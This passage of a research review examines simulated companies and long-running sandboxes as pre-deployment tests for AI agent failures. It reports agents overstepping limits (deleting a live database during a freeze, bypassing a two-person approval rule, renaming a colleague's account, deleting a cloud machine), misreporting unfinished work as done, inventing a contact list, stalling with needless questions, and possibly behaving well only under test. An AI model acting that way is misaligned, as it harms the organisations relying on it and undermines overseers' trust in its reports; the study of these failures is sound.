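# Simulated companies and long-running sandboxes as tests for AI agent failures before deployment

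## What these testbeds are and which failures they look for

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal someone has set for it. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest form as a loop in which the model reads its task and the record of its earlier steps, calls a tool, receives the result and repeats. The tools may be an email account, a web browser, a command line or a firm's accounting system. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold, and much of an agent's behaviour depends on it. For example, the agent in *Vending-Bench* received only the last 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of one), so it lost access to any older fact that it had not saved in its notes.

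A testbed is an artificial environment in which an agent works while software records its actions and their results. Since late 2024, several groups have built testbeds that imitate an organisation or a community, such as a software firm with a chat server, a small business with a bank balance, or a town with ten residents. Some builders mainly wanted to measure how much work agents can do. For safety, the question is whether testbeds can also show an organisation how an agent will fail there after weeks of work, before the organisation adopts it.

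### Failures that need an organisation around them

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's live production database during a freeze on all changes. Also in 2025, an Amazon agent called Kiro was given a bug to fix and an engineer's high-level permissions. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes, and took down a cloud service in mainland China for about thirteen hours. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) open *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a study of 695 documented incidents, with both cases. Kiro's case shows why a short test may give no warning, because an empty test environment would have had no approval rule to bypass and no service to take down.

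An integration failure is one that appears only when an agent works inside a larger system of records, people, rules and other agents. There are three kinds.

A **compounding failure** starts with an early error that persists and makes later errors more likely or more serious. For example, if an agent files an invoice under the wrong client, the payment reminders, the quarterly report and a credit decision will all use the wrong record. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say long-horizon planning is a weak spot for agents because nobody can check the plan against a correct answer and an early error affects every later step.

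A **side-effect failure** is an unwanted change to the environment that the task did not call for. For example, an agent told to free up space on a shared drive might delete the only signed copy of a contract. The agent may also not see the change happen. *World of Workflows* (2026) describes a testbed on the business software ServiceNow with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, where an edit to one record sets off edits in other databases. Frontier models consistently failed to predict those further edits and broke constraints without any visible sign.

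An **interaction failure** arises between agents, or between agents and people, and may not appear when each is tested alone. Reid and colleagues give an example in which a chatbot passes an employee's travel request to a booking agent but leaves out the departure city. The booking agent assumes the employee is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. The chatbot's message was accurate, and the booking agent's assumption was usually right.

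Real cases often mix the three. Reid and colleagues also describe an episode from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. A second agent, told to look the list up, created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching, more than eight hours each, while humans repeatedly told them that there was no list. The invention spread between agents, left a misleading file behind and took up more time each day. Creating the empty file did most to entrench it, yet few automatic checks would flag that step.

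### Why ordinary benchmarks miss them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compares most agent benchmarks to exams, in which the agent gets a bounded task, a clean environment and a score within minutes or hours. Several features of this format hide integration failures.

The software usually resets the environment after each task. This matters because, as Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) point out in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, evaluators may count runs as separate trials only if no run changes the conditions of another; otherwise a measure such as the probability that *k* independent attempts all succeed loses its meaning. But the reset also erases persistent state (the records, money, memory and relationships that carry over from one task or day to the next), and an early error causes later harm through that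 state. A survey of self-evolving agents, cited in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), notes that most agent benchmarks also reset the agent's own state between tasks, so they cannot measure whether its knowledge builds up or decays.

The scorer also tends to check only once, when the agent stops. Casheekar and Tangirala replayed fixed agent actions against a service that applied requested changes up to a quarter of a second late. None of the 150 delayed changes counted as successful when scored at the stopping point, but all 150 did when the scorer waited. When two runs shared the service, the earlier run altered the later one's score in 150 of 200 pairs. Casheekar and Tangirala introduced these delays deliberately, so the results don't show how often real benchmarks err. Better evidence on that comes from their review of the public documentation of ten benchmarks, six of which give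 no rule for operations still unfinished at scoring time. Office work involves many such operations, including queued payments and scheduled emails.

Most benchmarks also test one agent alone. Reid and colleagues argue that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together, and that failures between agents often emerge only after several rounds of interaction. These benchmarks also leave out the people around the agent or give them a fixed role. Wang and colleagues found that what a user can see, stop or undo depends on how an organisation has set up the agent, and benchmarks that fix the user's role don't vary these controls.

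Finally, the score covers only the requested result. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that an average success rate counts a harmless formatting error and a deleted file equally as failures. Worse, an agent that completes the task but deletes a file along the way gets a full score unless a check happens to cover that file. Many testbeds also award points for intermediate results, called checkpoints. These measure progress in more detail, but they too cover only the places where the designer expected something to happen.

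The tidiness of a test's materials can also affect how well agents score. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) measured this effect in a simulated pharmaceutical company rebuilt from records that a real firm had donated. Three agents worked on eight tasks, for 192 runs in all. In half the runs, the agent received a small set of files, typically nine, that an expert had picked for the task. In the other half, it received all the files that the employee in that role could see, which numbered in the hundreds. Agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria with the picked files and 68.0% with the full set. Once they had found the relevant evidence, they did about equally well in both conditions, so the loss came from searching. The 8.7-point gap is moderate and, with only eight tasks, uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 15.6), but it is a controlled measurement of how much preselecting files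 can raise an agent's score.

### Three conditions for a useful test

A test before adoption helps against integration failures only if it meets three conditions. It must **provoke** the failure by putting the agent in circumstances that cause it. A program, a second language model or a person reading the logs must then **detect** the failure. Finally, the finding must **transfer**, meaning that it also holds in real use.

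Software engineers have long worked on the first two, provoking and detecting failures. In the RIPR model, which *ChatGPT and Software Testing Education* (2023) summarises from Ammann and Offutt, a test exposes a fault only if it reaches the faulty line of code, the line puts the program into a wrong state, the wrong state spreads to the final state, and the tester can observe the part that is wrong. The first three steps correspond to provoking a failure and the fourth to detecting it. Researchers originally used only the first three. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) recounts that Li and Offutt added the fourth because an automated check also has to reveal the failure.

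Testers can provoke an integration failure in two ways. One is to let the agent run long enough for small errors to grow. This takes a lot of time and compute; a typical Vending-Bench run took five to ten hours and used about 25 million tokens. The other is to introduce faults deliberately. Reid and colleagues recommend injecting them at the points where agents hand over work or consult memory and tools, for example a corrupted intermediate result or two tools that contradict each other, and then measuring whether the system contains the fault or amplifies it. Injecting faults takes less time and compute, but it covers only the faults that somebody thought of.

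A useful test may still not provoke the failure in question. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them, running a hundred conversations in under ten minutes. The tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. But the tools that would have changed a customer's records returned invented answers in the right format, so no record ever changed. The paper lists persistent state and side effects as untested, so a clean result provides no evidence about either.

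Detection is harder than in ordinary software testing because nobody can list in advance every change an agent shouldn't make. Transfer, which has no counterpart in the RIPR model, is generally called external validity, the degree to which a testbed result holds in real organisations. An agent may fail because of a quirk of the simulation that no office has, or it may pass in the simulation and fail in the office. *SimVerity* (2026), a study of agents that control physical devices, concentrates on the second case because that error lets a bad agent through testing.

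Two problems specific to language models can keep test results from carrying over to deployment. The first is that testbeds often use user simulators, language models that play a customer, a colleague or another person, and these may not behave as people do. The second is evaluation awareness, an agent's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) observed that a test environment usually differs noticeably from the place of deployment, so a capable agent could learn to behave well only under test, much as some diesel cars lowered their emissions when they detected an emissions test.

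Only a comparison with real operation can show whether a finding from a simulation transfers. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports on a robotics method that combines many simulated trials with a few matched real ones. When the simulated outcomes predicted the real ones poorly, more simulation added no precision over the real trials alone. The simulated companies and worlds below have to meet all three conditions.

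### Three designs and their ancestry

This line of testbeds begins with the gridworlds that Leike and colleagues published in November 2017, grids of at most ten by ten cells in which a simple learning agent moved in four directions. In one of them, a box stood between the agent and its goal, and the shortest route pushed the box into a corner where it could not be retrieved. The agent's visible reward counted only the goal and the number of steps, while a second score, hidden from the agent, deducted points for the stranded box. Separating what the agent pursues from what the evaluator measures is still the basic way to catch side effects. Leike and colleagues offered the grids as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that misbehaves in them will probably misbehave in harder settings. The environment reset after at most 100 steps, and they left out problems with several agents, which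 were harder to express as grids.

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, April 2023) put 25 language-model agents with lasting memories into Smallville, a small simulated town, for two days of game time. The researchers gave one agent the wish to hold a Valentine's Day party, and other agents spread the invitations and turned up. The town was designed to produce believable behaviour, not to test safety. But some of the agents' most common errors, failing to retrieve relevant memories and embellishing them, would matter in any office.

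Testbeds for agents at work have since taken three forms. The **simulated workplace with separate tasks** gives an agent office tools, colleagues and a list of unconnected assignments. Its best-known example is TheAgentCompany, an imaginary software firm that Xu, Song and colleagues built from open-source office software (*The Agent Company*, December 2024). This design most closely resembles office work, but according to Hua and Lian, each task creates or resets its own environment, so errors have little chance to compound from one task to the next.

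In a **business simulation with one long run**, the agent manages a single company, and the consequences of its decisions accumulate. *Vending-Bench* (February 2025), in which the agent runs a vending machine, established this format. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a startup that the agent manages for a simulated year, with staff to pay and some clients who act in bad faith. A balance sheet makes compounding errors easy to see, but it shows other harm only when that harm costs the company money.

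In a **shared world with many agents**, the agents act in one persistent environment and affect each other. Emergence World (May 2026) ran ten agents per world for fifteen days. This kind of testbed gives interaction failures the most opportunity to occur, but it has no single task, so there is no obvious standard of correct behaviour to score against.

The newest designs don't fit neatly into one of these categories. In *OfficeTown* (October 2026), files, messages and decisions persist across a simulated organisation and shape later assignments. *AutoBuddy* (November 2026) generates a company and places an always-on agent in one employee's workspace, where it must find its own tasks.

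### Learning by adoption instead

If simulation cannot find integration failures, organisations will learn of them by adopting agents. This need not be reckless if a firm begins with narrow permissions and human review. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that most deployments were this cautious, consisting of internal assistants whose output people or programs can check and tightly restricted agents for customers. Firms rarely connected several agents on purpose, so there is still little practical evidence about interaction failures, and more will come only as firms loosen those restrictions. Gradual adoption also works best for errors that surface quickly and can be reversed. It works less well for a deleted database, which may be impossible to restore, or for an error that compounds over weeks before anyone notices.

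The problem is worse at scale because many organisations may adopt the same model at about the same time. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same base model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs, so one agent may not work as a backup for another. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) extends the concern to markets, where separate firms' agents may converge on similar strategies without the firms agreeing to do so. Buying from a different vendor only partly helps. In a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

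## A simulated software company and its separate tasks

TheAgentCompany places an agent in a simulated software startup. The agent reads an assignment, works on it with the firm's software and staff, and stops when it considers the job finished. An evaluation program then scores the result, and the environment resets before the next assignment. Xu and colleagues built it to estimate how much office work agents could take over, so their main results measure capability. But when they examined the runs, they also found failures that an employer would want to know about before adopting agents.

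### The company and its staff

The agent works inside a Docker container, a Linux system isolated from the rest of the evaluator's machine. The container serves as the agent's laptop and has a web browser, a code editor and a command line.

From there the agent can reach the company intranet, which runs on four open-source programs. GitLab stores source code and a technical wiki, ownCloud holds shared documents, Plane tracks tasks and work plans, and RocketChat carries messages between staff. Xu and colleagues filled these programs with data from real software projects and material they prepared themselves. Any research group can host the whole company on its own machines, so groups can test agents under the same conditions, and no outside vendor can change the software between tests.

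A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every experiment, plays the agent's 17 colleagues. Each colleague has a profile with a name, role, responsibilities and projects, and the agent can write to any of them on RocketChat. Some tasks depend on these conversations. In one, a department wants more equipment than its budget allows, and the agent has to negotiate a smaller order. In another, the agent must schedule a meeting between two employees by asking each which days are free. Simulated colleagues make it possible to test whether an agent misunderstands or forgets the people it works with, though how closely they resemble real staff is a separate problem.

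### Checkpoints and the score

Each of the 175 tasks has a written instruction, code that sets up the starting state, a list of checkpoints and an evaluator, a program that tests whether the agent reached each checkpoint. In one finance task, the agent fills in a section of a US tax form. It must use the files named in the instruction and ask the finance director, David Wong, about anything ambiguous. The agent earns five points if all 16 answers are correct and three points if it contacted Wong.

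Most evaluators are short Python functions that check the state of the company, such as whether a file exists, a server responds or the chat log contains a certain message. Some also check the agent's browsing history. In 51 tasks, many of which end in a written document, Claude 3.5 Sonnet can grade the work against a rubric if keyword matching is inconclusive.

Some evidence favours inspecting the finished work. In preliminary experiments for *CORPGEN*, a study of agents with many office tasks at once, Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026) found that judgments of success based on the output files agreed with human labels about 90% of the time. Agreement was only about 40% when a language model judged from the record of the agent's actions.

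TheAgentCompany reports two scores for each task. The full completion score, S_full, is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. The partial completion score also gives credit for unfinished work:

S_partial = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × S_full

Suppose a task has four points and the agent earns two. Then S_partial = 0.5 × (2/4) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. With three points the score would be 0.375, and with all four it would be 1. The last point is worth five times as much as each of the others because Xu and colleagues wanted to reward finishing the task.

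One of the paper's examples shows how an agent can score 0.25. The agent had to close a work cycle, or sprint, for a database project. It earned three points for moving the unfinished issues to the next sprint and notifying the people responsible. It then earned one point out of two because it downloaded the code but failed to run a script that measures how much of the code the tests cover. It never wrote the report or dealt with the manager's feedback, so it finished with four points out of eight.

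The choice of scoring rule affects how capable agents appear. Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) compiled *Messier*, a collection of results from 30 agent benchmarks, and recalculated stored results under different rules. When a task counted as a success only if every check passed, the success rate could be near zero even though agents had passed many of the checks. They list 541 checks for TheAgentCompany's 175 tasks, or about three per task.

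An agent can also get full credit for a correct final product even if the evaluator misjudged an intermediate check. This protects agents from faulty evaluators, but it gives less weight to how they reached the result, which is often what matters for safety.

### Where the tasks came from

Xu and colleagues began with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and the tasks they involve. For each occupation, they multiplied the number of workers by the median salary to estimate its total economic value. Managers, nurses, software developers and financial managers ranked high. After removing jobs that need physical labour, they chose a software company because it employs people in several of the remaining occupations.

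The researchers drew on the O*NET lists, their own work experience and brainstorming with language models to create the individual tasks. The final set has 69 tasks in software development, 29 in human resources, 28 in project management, 15 in administration, 14 in data science, 12 in finance and 8 in other areas. Twenty students, engineers and project managers spent about 3,000 person-hours on them over two months, an average of 17 hours per task. Each task's creator had to supply a screenshot showing that a correct solution earned full marks, and someone who had not worked on the task did a final check.

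Xu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The tasks are fairly straightforward because a program has to grade the results, and they exclude open-ended work such as designing a system or thinking of new products. Xu and colleagues also based the tasks mostly on their own idea of office work, which may differ from what companies need. How well any small set of tasks represents a job is a wider problem for these testbeds. They also tried only two scaffolds.

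They also have no human baseline. People completed every task to confirm that it was possible, but nobody measured how often an ordinary employee would succeed. A single task can take from ten minutes to several hours, and the team couldn't afford to recruit enough qualified people. An agent that completes 30% of the tasks is unreliable, but the results don't show how far it falls short of a new employee with the same instructions.

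### How far the scores have moved

In the first version, from December 2024, the best agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and completed 24.0% of the tasks. In the 2025 revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3% and had an average partial score of 39.3%. It took about 27 steps and cost $4.20 per task. Both models ran in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold for coding and web browsing, but Gemini ran in a newer version, so some of the improvement may come from the scaffold.

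Gemini's results varied widely by type of work. It completed 38% of the software development tasks but only one of the 12 finance tasks. It completed 41% of the tasks that involved Plane and 13% of those that involved ownCloud, whose web-based office programs confused most agents. Xu and colleagues suspect that training data explains part of the gap between coding and administration, because much code is public while companies keep their administrative records private. If so, a firm can't use an agent's coding ability to judge how well it will handle the firm's accounts.

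In *TheMCPCompany*, Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (2025) adapted the same 175 tasks and tested newer models on them in October 2025. They gave the models access to the intranet through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to software tools. This lets an agent send a message, for example, by calling a tool instead of clicking through a web page. They compared agents that had a text-based browser, a search function for finding the right tools, or a short list of the required tools chosen in advance.

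| Model | Browser | Tool search | Required tools supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.9% | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.4% | 39.4% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 | 40.0% | 42.3% | 44.6% |

The percentages show the share of tasks completed in full. GPT-5's 40.0% with a browser is the result most comparable to Gemini's 30.3%, although the comparison is inexact because the instructions and evaluators were adapted. The choice of tools had about as much effect as the choice of model. Opus 4.1 gained 16.6 points when it was given the required tools, slightly more than the 16-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first version and GPT-5 with a browser. In a real office, nobody would select the tools for each task beforehand, so the right-hand column is best read as an upper bound for these models.

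All of these models are now old. Developers often change which tests they report, so new models may not have scores on an older testbed. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) examined 57 model cards, the reports laboratories publish alongside their models. Only about a third of the agent results in a card could be compared with results for the same laboratory's previous flagship model.

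Related tests suggest that agents have since improved considerably. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that nine models from five providers now complete more than 80% of the 690 tasks in an office benchmark from 2024. Current models would probably also do much better on TheAgentCompany than the 48% in the table. But Krsteski and colleagues found in July 2026 that office work was still the hardest of the five groups of benchmarks they compared.

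### The failures it exposed

Xu and colleagues describe three kinds of mistake that surprised them. They don't count how often each occurred, so these cases show only that such mistakes can happen.

In one task, the agent asked a colleague called Alex whom it should introduce itself to next, and Alex recommended Chen Xinyi. A person would then have contacted Chen, but the agent considered the task complete and stopped, which is a very ordinary kind of interaction failure. Alex also mistakenly described Chen as a member of the frontend team, while the company's staff list has her as human resources manager.

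A welcome pop-up in ownCloud blocked another agent. Its scaffold, OpenHands, read web pages as text, and the agent couldn't click the "x" to close the pop-up. A second scaffold, OWL RolePlay, worked from images of the page and had less trouble with pop-ups, but it clicked on the wrong things more often. An agent that calls ownCloud's functions directly would never encounter the pop-up. This failure depends heavily on the scaffold, so a firm that tests an agent with one scaffold and adopts it with another could miss problems like this one, or worry about problems it won't have.

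The most troubling case also began on RocketChat. An agent needed to question a particular employee but couldn't find that person, so it changed another user's name to the one it was looking for. Xu and colleagues describe this as a shortcut that skips the hard part of a task. It is also a side-effect failure, because the agent altered a company record it had no reason to change. In a real firm, anyone who later looked up that name would have found the wrong account and could have sent messages to the wrong person.

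Esfandiarpoor and colleagues found a less dramatic mistake with similar consequences. They studied tasks that GPT-4.1 completed when given the right tools but failed when it had to search for them. In a third of these failures, the agent departed from its instructions after finding a tool that looked suitable. For example, if the task called for a private message and the agent first found a tool for posting in a channel, it posted there and tagged the recipient. This would be a serious error if the message contained confidential information.

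Comparing OpenHands with OWL RolePlay is also relevant to interaction failures, because OWL divides the work between several agents. With GPT-4o, the single OpenHands agent completed 15 tasks (8.6%) and the multi-agent system completed 7 (4.0%). Xu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to handovers between agents. OWL's main agent gave web browsing to a specialised agent, which often ran out of steps before it finished. The main agent then revised its plan and delegated the work again, but the browsing agent often failed to resume where it had stopped.

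This explanation is plausible, and the handover problem is real, but the comparison is weak evidence that multi-agent systems do worse in general. The two scaffolds also differ in how they read web pages, and the detailed results list a second model, o3-mini, alongside GPT-4o in the OWL system. A fair test would keep the models and tools the same and change only the number of agents.

### What resets and checkpoints hide

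TheAgentCompany could provoke the mistake of renaming a user, but it couldn't show how that mistake would harm a company over the following weeks. When the task ended, the environment returned to its starting state and the account had its proper name again, so no messages in later tasks went to the wrong person.

Even without the reset, the checkpoints would probably have missed the change, because few people would think to check that every employee still has the right name. An agent could even pass a checkpoint by renaming somebody and messaging that account, if the checkpoint tested only for a message to a user with a given name.

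*TheMCPCompany* reports a more destructive incident. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues added 17 tasks on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine during these tests. They cite the deletion, which cannot be reversed, as a reason for caution about real use, and note that their evaluation focuses on whether agents complete the task.

The Azure tasks also raise doubts about how far results from the simulated company apply elsewhere. Ten required a single action, such as deleting a named resource, and the best models completed nine. The other seven involved several connected services, for example repairing a web application, and no model completed more than one. The agents tended to assume the most common cause of a problem and often didn't check whether their repair had worked. On TheAgentCompany's simpler programs, the same models often did test their solutions.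 Seven tasks is a small sample, but the results suggest that agents that are careful in a simple environment may not be careful in a complicated one.

Finally, TheAgentCompany tells the agent what to do and often where to look. The finance task, for example, gives the exact location of each file. Real employees usually have to work out which requests are still open and which documents matter. In the comparison by Hua and Lian, agents found enough evidence for 90.4% of the grading criteria when given the files an expert had picked, but for only 72.8% when given the full set.

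### Agents that must find their own work

AutoBuddy-Bench, which *AutoBuddy* introduced in November 2026, gives the agent no instructions. The agent gets access to one employee's email, chats, calendar and files on a given date, and has to work out what that employee still needs to do.

A generator first creates a company with a consistent past. It starts from a short description of the business, then adds employees with dated job histories and access rights. Next it generates events such as sales, experiments and payroll entries, and records when each fact was true. Finally, it turns this history into messages and documents. Because the generator has the company's history and rules, it can calculate the correct outcome of each task.

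In an example from the paper, three model-training experiments finish. A laboratory rule allows comparisons only between models trained on the same data, and the model with the best result used more data than the others. The agent should therefore recommend the best of the comparable models. To work this out, it must find both the results and the rule.

The main test covers six simulated months and contains 120 tasks for 44 employees. Of the tasks, 49 involve business systems such as customer support and invoicing, 54 involve documents or messages, and 17 involve research or staffing reports. The agent first explores the workspace with read-only access and lists the tasks it finds. It then carries out each correctly identified task in a new session where it can make changes. The grader compares the workspace before and after each task. For tasks in business systems, the agent fails if it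 changed an unrelated record. This check could catch something like the renamed user, but it applies to fewer than half of the tasks.

*AutoBuddy* tested 17 models three times each. Average scores, on a 0 to 1 scale, ranged from 0.23 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.70 for Claude Opus 5.5. The weakest models lost most of their points by overlooking tasks, and Haiku missed about 60 of the 120 in each run. The strongest models found nearly all the tasks but made mistakes in carrying them out.

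Some of these mistakes would be hard for an employer to notice. In 27.5% of the tasks it attempted, GPT-5.4 mini reported that it had finished without making any change the grader could credit. In one of them, it found an old reply saying that a document had been sent, and took this as proof that a new request was complete. It never opened the document that the new request mentioned.

Other low scores are harder to interpret. GPT-6.1 Sol found 98.9% of the tasks, the most of any model, but scored only 0.54 overall because it stopped to ask a question or reported a problem in 41% of its attempts. In a similar case, GPT-6 Luna found two requests from the same person with different rules for which invoices to send. It asked which rule applied, sent no invoices and scored zero. *AutoBuddy* treats this as an error because the two requests were separate tasks and the agent had permission to complete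 both. But a finance manager might prefer an unnecessary question to an invoice sent by mistake, so a higher score here doesn't always mean a safer agent.

AutoBuddy-Bench also leaves out much of the harm that misunderstood work could cause. Across 51 runs, agents listed 1,663 tasks that the employee didn't need to do. About 60% were requests that somebody had already answered, and 28% belonged to a colleague. The benchmark records these errors but doesn't let the agent carry out the unnecessary work. Of the finished requests that Grok 4.7 listed, it treated 88% as still open, yet it had the fourth-highest overall score. In a real office, the same agent might repeat a payment or interfere with a colleague's project.

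The simulated history is long, but the agent works through very little of it. The agent begins each employee's day with an empty task list, and most of the 94 employee-days in the test contain only one task. When a day has several tasks, they share a workspace, so one task can change the records that another needs. If the agent then fails the affected business task, the benchmark excludes that task from the score, which happened up to seven times in a run. This is fair to the agent, since the expected answer may no longer be correct, but it means the score omits cases in which one task disrupts another.

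### Many tasks in one session

Jaye and colleagues studied workload more directly by combining 46 office tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, into a single session of up to six hours. The agent had to keep track of all the tasks, choose what to do next and avoid confusing one file with another. They also ran sessions with about 12, 23 and 35 tasks to measure the effect of workload.

All three basic agents completed a smaller share of the work in the largest session than in the smallest. One agent's share fell from 16.7% to 8.7%, another's from 25.0% to 14.1% and the third's from 8.3% to 4.3%. The consistency is suggestive, but the numbers of completed tasks are tiny. The first agent completed two of 12 tasks in the smallest session and four of 46 in the largest, so one fewer success in the smallest session would have eliminated its decline.

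Jaye and colleagues propose several causes. The agent's memory fills up with details of unfinished tasks, and it may apply information from one task to another. For example, if it is writing both a sales report and an engineering report, an instruction to update "the Q4 spreadsheet" becomes ambiguous. Tasks can also depend on each other, and the agent has to keep reconsidering its priorities. The researchers observed early failures spreading to dependent tasks, so failures compounded within a single session. However, the completion rates don't show how much each cause contributed.

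CorpGen is a scaffold that Jaye and colleagues designed to reduce these problems. It keeps long-term and daily plans, gives complicated operations to separate agents, summarises older information and stores successful sequences of actions for reuse. In the best-known result, CorpGen raised the number of completed tasks from two (4.3%) to seven (15.2%), but those runs used a separate session for each type of application. When the same basic agent faced all 46 tasks together, CorpGen raised the number only from two to four (8.7%).

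CorpGen also skips a task after three failed attempts so that the agent can continue with the rest. This is sensible when time is short, and the benchmark counts the skipped task as a failure. People in an office would also need to know whether those attempts left behind a half-edited spreadsheet or a misleading message, which could affect work on later days. Jaye and colleagues designed their agents to remember work from one day to the next, but ran all their experiments within a single day.

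## Business simulations and errors that compound

Small error rates compound over a long job. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failed step ruins the task, an agent completes n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 100 steps about 37% of the time. Some business simulations need thousands of steps. At 99.9% accuracy per step, an agent would complete 3,000 steps without an error only about 5% of the time.

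If the agent catches and repairs 90% of its errors before they do any harm, 99% accuracy per step leaves only one step in a thousand with a lasting error. The agent then completes the same 100 steps about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges the formula to give the task length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s, which is roughly ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step. For a success rate of 50%, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%, so repairing nine errors out of ten lets the agent handle tasks about ten times as long.

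The formula assumes that each step is equally risky whatever happened before it. This is rarely true in a business, because errors such as a misfiled invoice stay in the company's records. They also stay in the agent's context, the text the model reads before each step, where they may make the model less accurate.

### When a model reads its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of context with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the result. They ran seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

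A running total carries old mistakes forward, so Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it already had. This accuracy fell too, so the models were making new mistakes more often as the run went on.

The decline in accuracy could have come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start even with an error-free history, so length caused part of the decline. It fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed almost perfect on error-free histories,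 but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

Self-conditioning makes runs that contain a mistake go worse, but it doesn't change the chance of a flawless run because it starts only after the first mistake. Suppose an agent makes mistakes on 1% of its steps until its first uncorrected mistake and on 5% afterwards. It still has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps perfectly, but its average number of mistakes rises from 1 to about 2.5. A test that fails the agent at its first mistake would not detect this increase, although a business that kept trading would lose money on every extra mistake.

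However, Qwen3 thinking models, which reason at length before answering, showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in their history was wrong. Agents today generally run on models of this kind, so the effect may now be much weaker. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it never referred back to earlier answers, which they suggest may explain the immunity. An agent running a business can't ignore its past in this way, because it has to rely on its own notes and emails to know what it ordered and whom it paid. If those are wrong, even careful reasoning will start from a false premise.

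### Whether failure becomes more likely as a task goes on

Adding up numbers is very different from office work. METR, a research organisation, collected more realistic evidence by testing agents on 170 tasks in software, security and related areas and comparing their success with the time each task takes a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate for each minute a person would need fitted these results about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve.

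In this model, each agent has a half-life. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The model predicts that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). METR had estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about a quarter.

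Ord takes the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts which must all succeed, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better on long tasks. They completed about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then imply about 6% at twelve hours, but they completed more than 20%. They may have been better at correcting earlier errors, but the human results also combined people of different ability, which alone could produce the same pattern.

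Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026, after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. The curve has an extra parameter, k, which describes how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. On these estimates, failure would become less likely the further an agent gets, which would be reassuring to anyone planning to run one for weeks.

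*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data can't support this conclusion. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task but a 10% chance for each hour of a hard one. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. The second hour looks much safer than the first, although neither failure rate has changed, because almost all the long tasks the agent completes are easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves the general result that no curve of the usual shapes, however precisely measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

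Running the same tasks repeatedly helps show whether an agent's failure rate changes as it works. If the rate is constant, the agent should succeed in both of two separate attempts at a one-hour task as often as it succeeds in one attempt at a two-hour task, which is 41% of the time in the example. If it succeeds less often on the two-hour task, its failure rate must be rising.

When Zhao applied this method to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. In METR's first data release, the five strongest models all showed evidence of a rising rate. In the second release, three of five models showed this in the most careful comparison, but none of the ten strongest did when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people at work. Even if the rate does rise, errors may be compounding within a task, or long tasks may be harder for agents than the human time suggests.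 To distinguish these explanations, Zhao recommends observing the same task at several lengths and inserting errors.

### How Vending-Bench works

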